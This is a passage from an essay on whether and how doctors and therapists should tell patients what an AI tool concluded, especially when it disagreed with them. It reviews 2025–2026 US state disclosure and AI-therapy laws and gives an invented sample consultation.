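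If a doctor doesn't mention the AI, the patient may still find out later. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been talking to a chatbot and not a human provider. It also describes an experiment outside healthcare in which people who thought their partner was using AI-written replies found that partner less cooperative. When they didn't know about the AI, they judged the partner more favourably. This gives doctors a reason to stay quiet, but it also suggests that a patient who starts to suspect AI use will hold it against the doctor.

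I think the indirect wording becomes concealment when the patient might choose differently after hearing exactly what the AI said. "A few points worth exploring" is fair if the AI wants the doctor to ask about sleep. It is misleading if the AI recommends an immediate biopsy and the doctor has advised waiting six months, or if the doctor does not intend to explore anything. It is also misleading to answer vaguely when the patient asks directly whether the AI agreed. Doctors are not neutral judges of which disagreements are minor, because silence benefits their reputation, so they should mention a disagreement when in doubt.

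### What the law requires

Some US states require doctors to disclose their use of AI. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must tell their patients. The rule covers AI recommendations on treatment based on a patient's medical record. A human doctor in Texas who consulted CareBot would probably have this duty, although CareBot might have used only the conversation and not a medical record. Saying "one of my tools" might not be enough, because it doesn't identify the tool as AI.

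A second Texas rule, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect in January 2026. A provider who uses AI in relation to treatment must give the patient a clear notice in plain language, normally by the day treatment starts. Because the notice tells patients that they are interacting with an AI system, it would fit a patient who talks to CareBot better than one whose doctor consults it privately. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the rule as applying when the patient interacts with the AI, and adds that the law doesn't make clear how physicians should disclose that they use AI.

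California is more lenient if a professional checks the AI's work. According to Legilist's *SB 503*, the state requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. A doctor who reviewed CareBot's message before passing it on would not need to add one.

Other states restrict AI in therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed therapists to let AI interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication", which includes working with them on treatment plans. If CareBot told a client that CBT was unsuitable, that would almost certainly count, and the therapist could face a penalty of up to $10,000. The act excludes physicians from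 its definition of a licensed professional, so this limit applies to psychologists but apparently not to psychiatrists.

Colorado's restrictions, in force since 12 August 2026, could allow something closer to the Penn State session, with a human therapist, a client and CareBot meeting live. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) lets AI communicate with a therapy client only if the professional takes part in real time, and the professional must review and approve any treatment recommendation the AI generates. The session would also have to meet the act's other conditions. A company that sold "Dr. Alex" as a therapist would find it harder to comply, because the act bans terms that imply a chatbot's output is equivalent to a professional's services. Research under an ethics board's oversight is exempt.

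None of these laws requires a doctor to report what the AI concluded. In Illinois, AI can't communicate with therapy clients directly, so a therapist who consults it privately must also decide how much of its conclusion to pass on. Such restrictions make the therapist's wording more important.

### A sample exchange

The exchange below is an invented illustration. The doctor is human, and the patient is stressed at work.

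> "I think CBT would suit you," the doctor says. "I'd like to check that with an AI program, if you don't mind." The patient agrees. A minute later, the doctor says, "It disagrees with me. You mentioned waking up tired, and it suggests ruling out a sleep disorder before we start therapy. That's a reasonable point. Do you snore, or has anyone noticed you stop breathing at night?" The patient says no, and adds that the tiredness comes only in the weeks before a deadline. "Then I still recommend CBT," the doctor says. "The program had only my notes, and they didn't mention the deadlines. But I could be wrong, so let's check your sleep again in three weeks. If it's no better, we'll look into a sleep disorder." The patient asks how often the program is right. "I don't know how often it's right in cases like yours," the doctor says. "If you'd like another opinion, I can refer you to a colleague."

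The doctor makes a recommendation before consulting the AI. This step has the best experimental support. In the German vignettes by Schaffernak and colleagues, an independent first assessment largely protected patients' trust, although those patients never learned whether the AI disagreed.

The argument for asking patients' permission is based on surveys. Most of Pew's respondents wanted to know about AI in diagnosis and have more say over it, but this doesn't show that asking permission would preserve their trust. A spoken request might satisfy the first Texas rule, but the second requires written notice.

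Telling the patient "It disagrees with me" is a judgement call that follows Sundar's advice more than Chen's. The patient has just agreed to the check and will expect to hear the result. A doctor who had consulted the AI privately could reasonably have gone straight to the question about snoring.

Some experimental evidence supports giving a reason. In the Milan experiment, an added explanation prevented much of the fall in trust. That experiment came closest to testing wording, but it didn't compare a direct statement with a tactful one. Explanations can also mislead, as they did in the skin-cancer experiment, so the doctor in the example checks the AI's reason against the patient's answers before accepting or rejecting it.

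The extra questions are the sort of visible effort Sundar recommends. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read a scan twice, but nobody seems to have tested whether extra effort has a similar effect in a therapy session. The questions are worth asking even if they don't increase trust, because the AI might be right.

The doctor's reason for discounting the AI is specific to this patient, who can confirm it. Unlike the reason in Sundar's example, it requires no knowledge of the training data. The doctor also keeps responsibility for the decision, as the Australian participants wanted. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, likewise reports that patients' comfort with AI depends on human oversight.

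Bettelheim reports that mock jurors were more lenient towards doctors when the jurors knew the AI's error rate. A doctor who has a relevant error rate should therefore share it, even if it is low and makes the AI's objection more convincing.

Offering a referral fits what some patients in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* did on their own when their AI disagreed with a physician.

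The three-week trial seems reasonable only because the stakes are low. If the AI had flagged a possible cancer that the doctor thought harmless, waiting to see how the patient felt would be a poor way to settle the disagreement. The doctor should then offer a prompt test or a reading by a colleague who has seen neither answer, even if this makes the patient more anxious.
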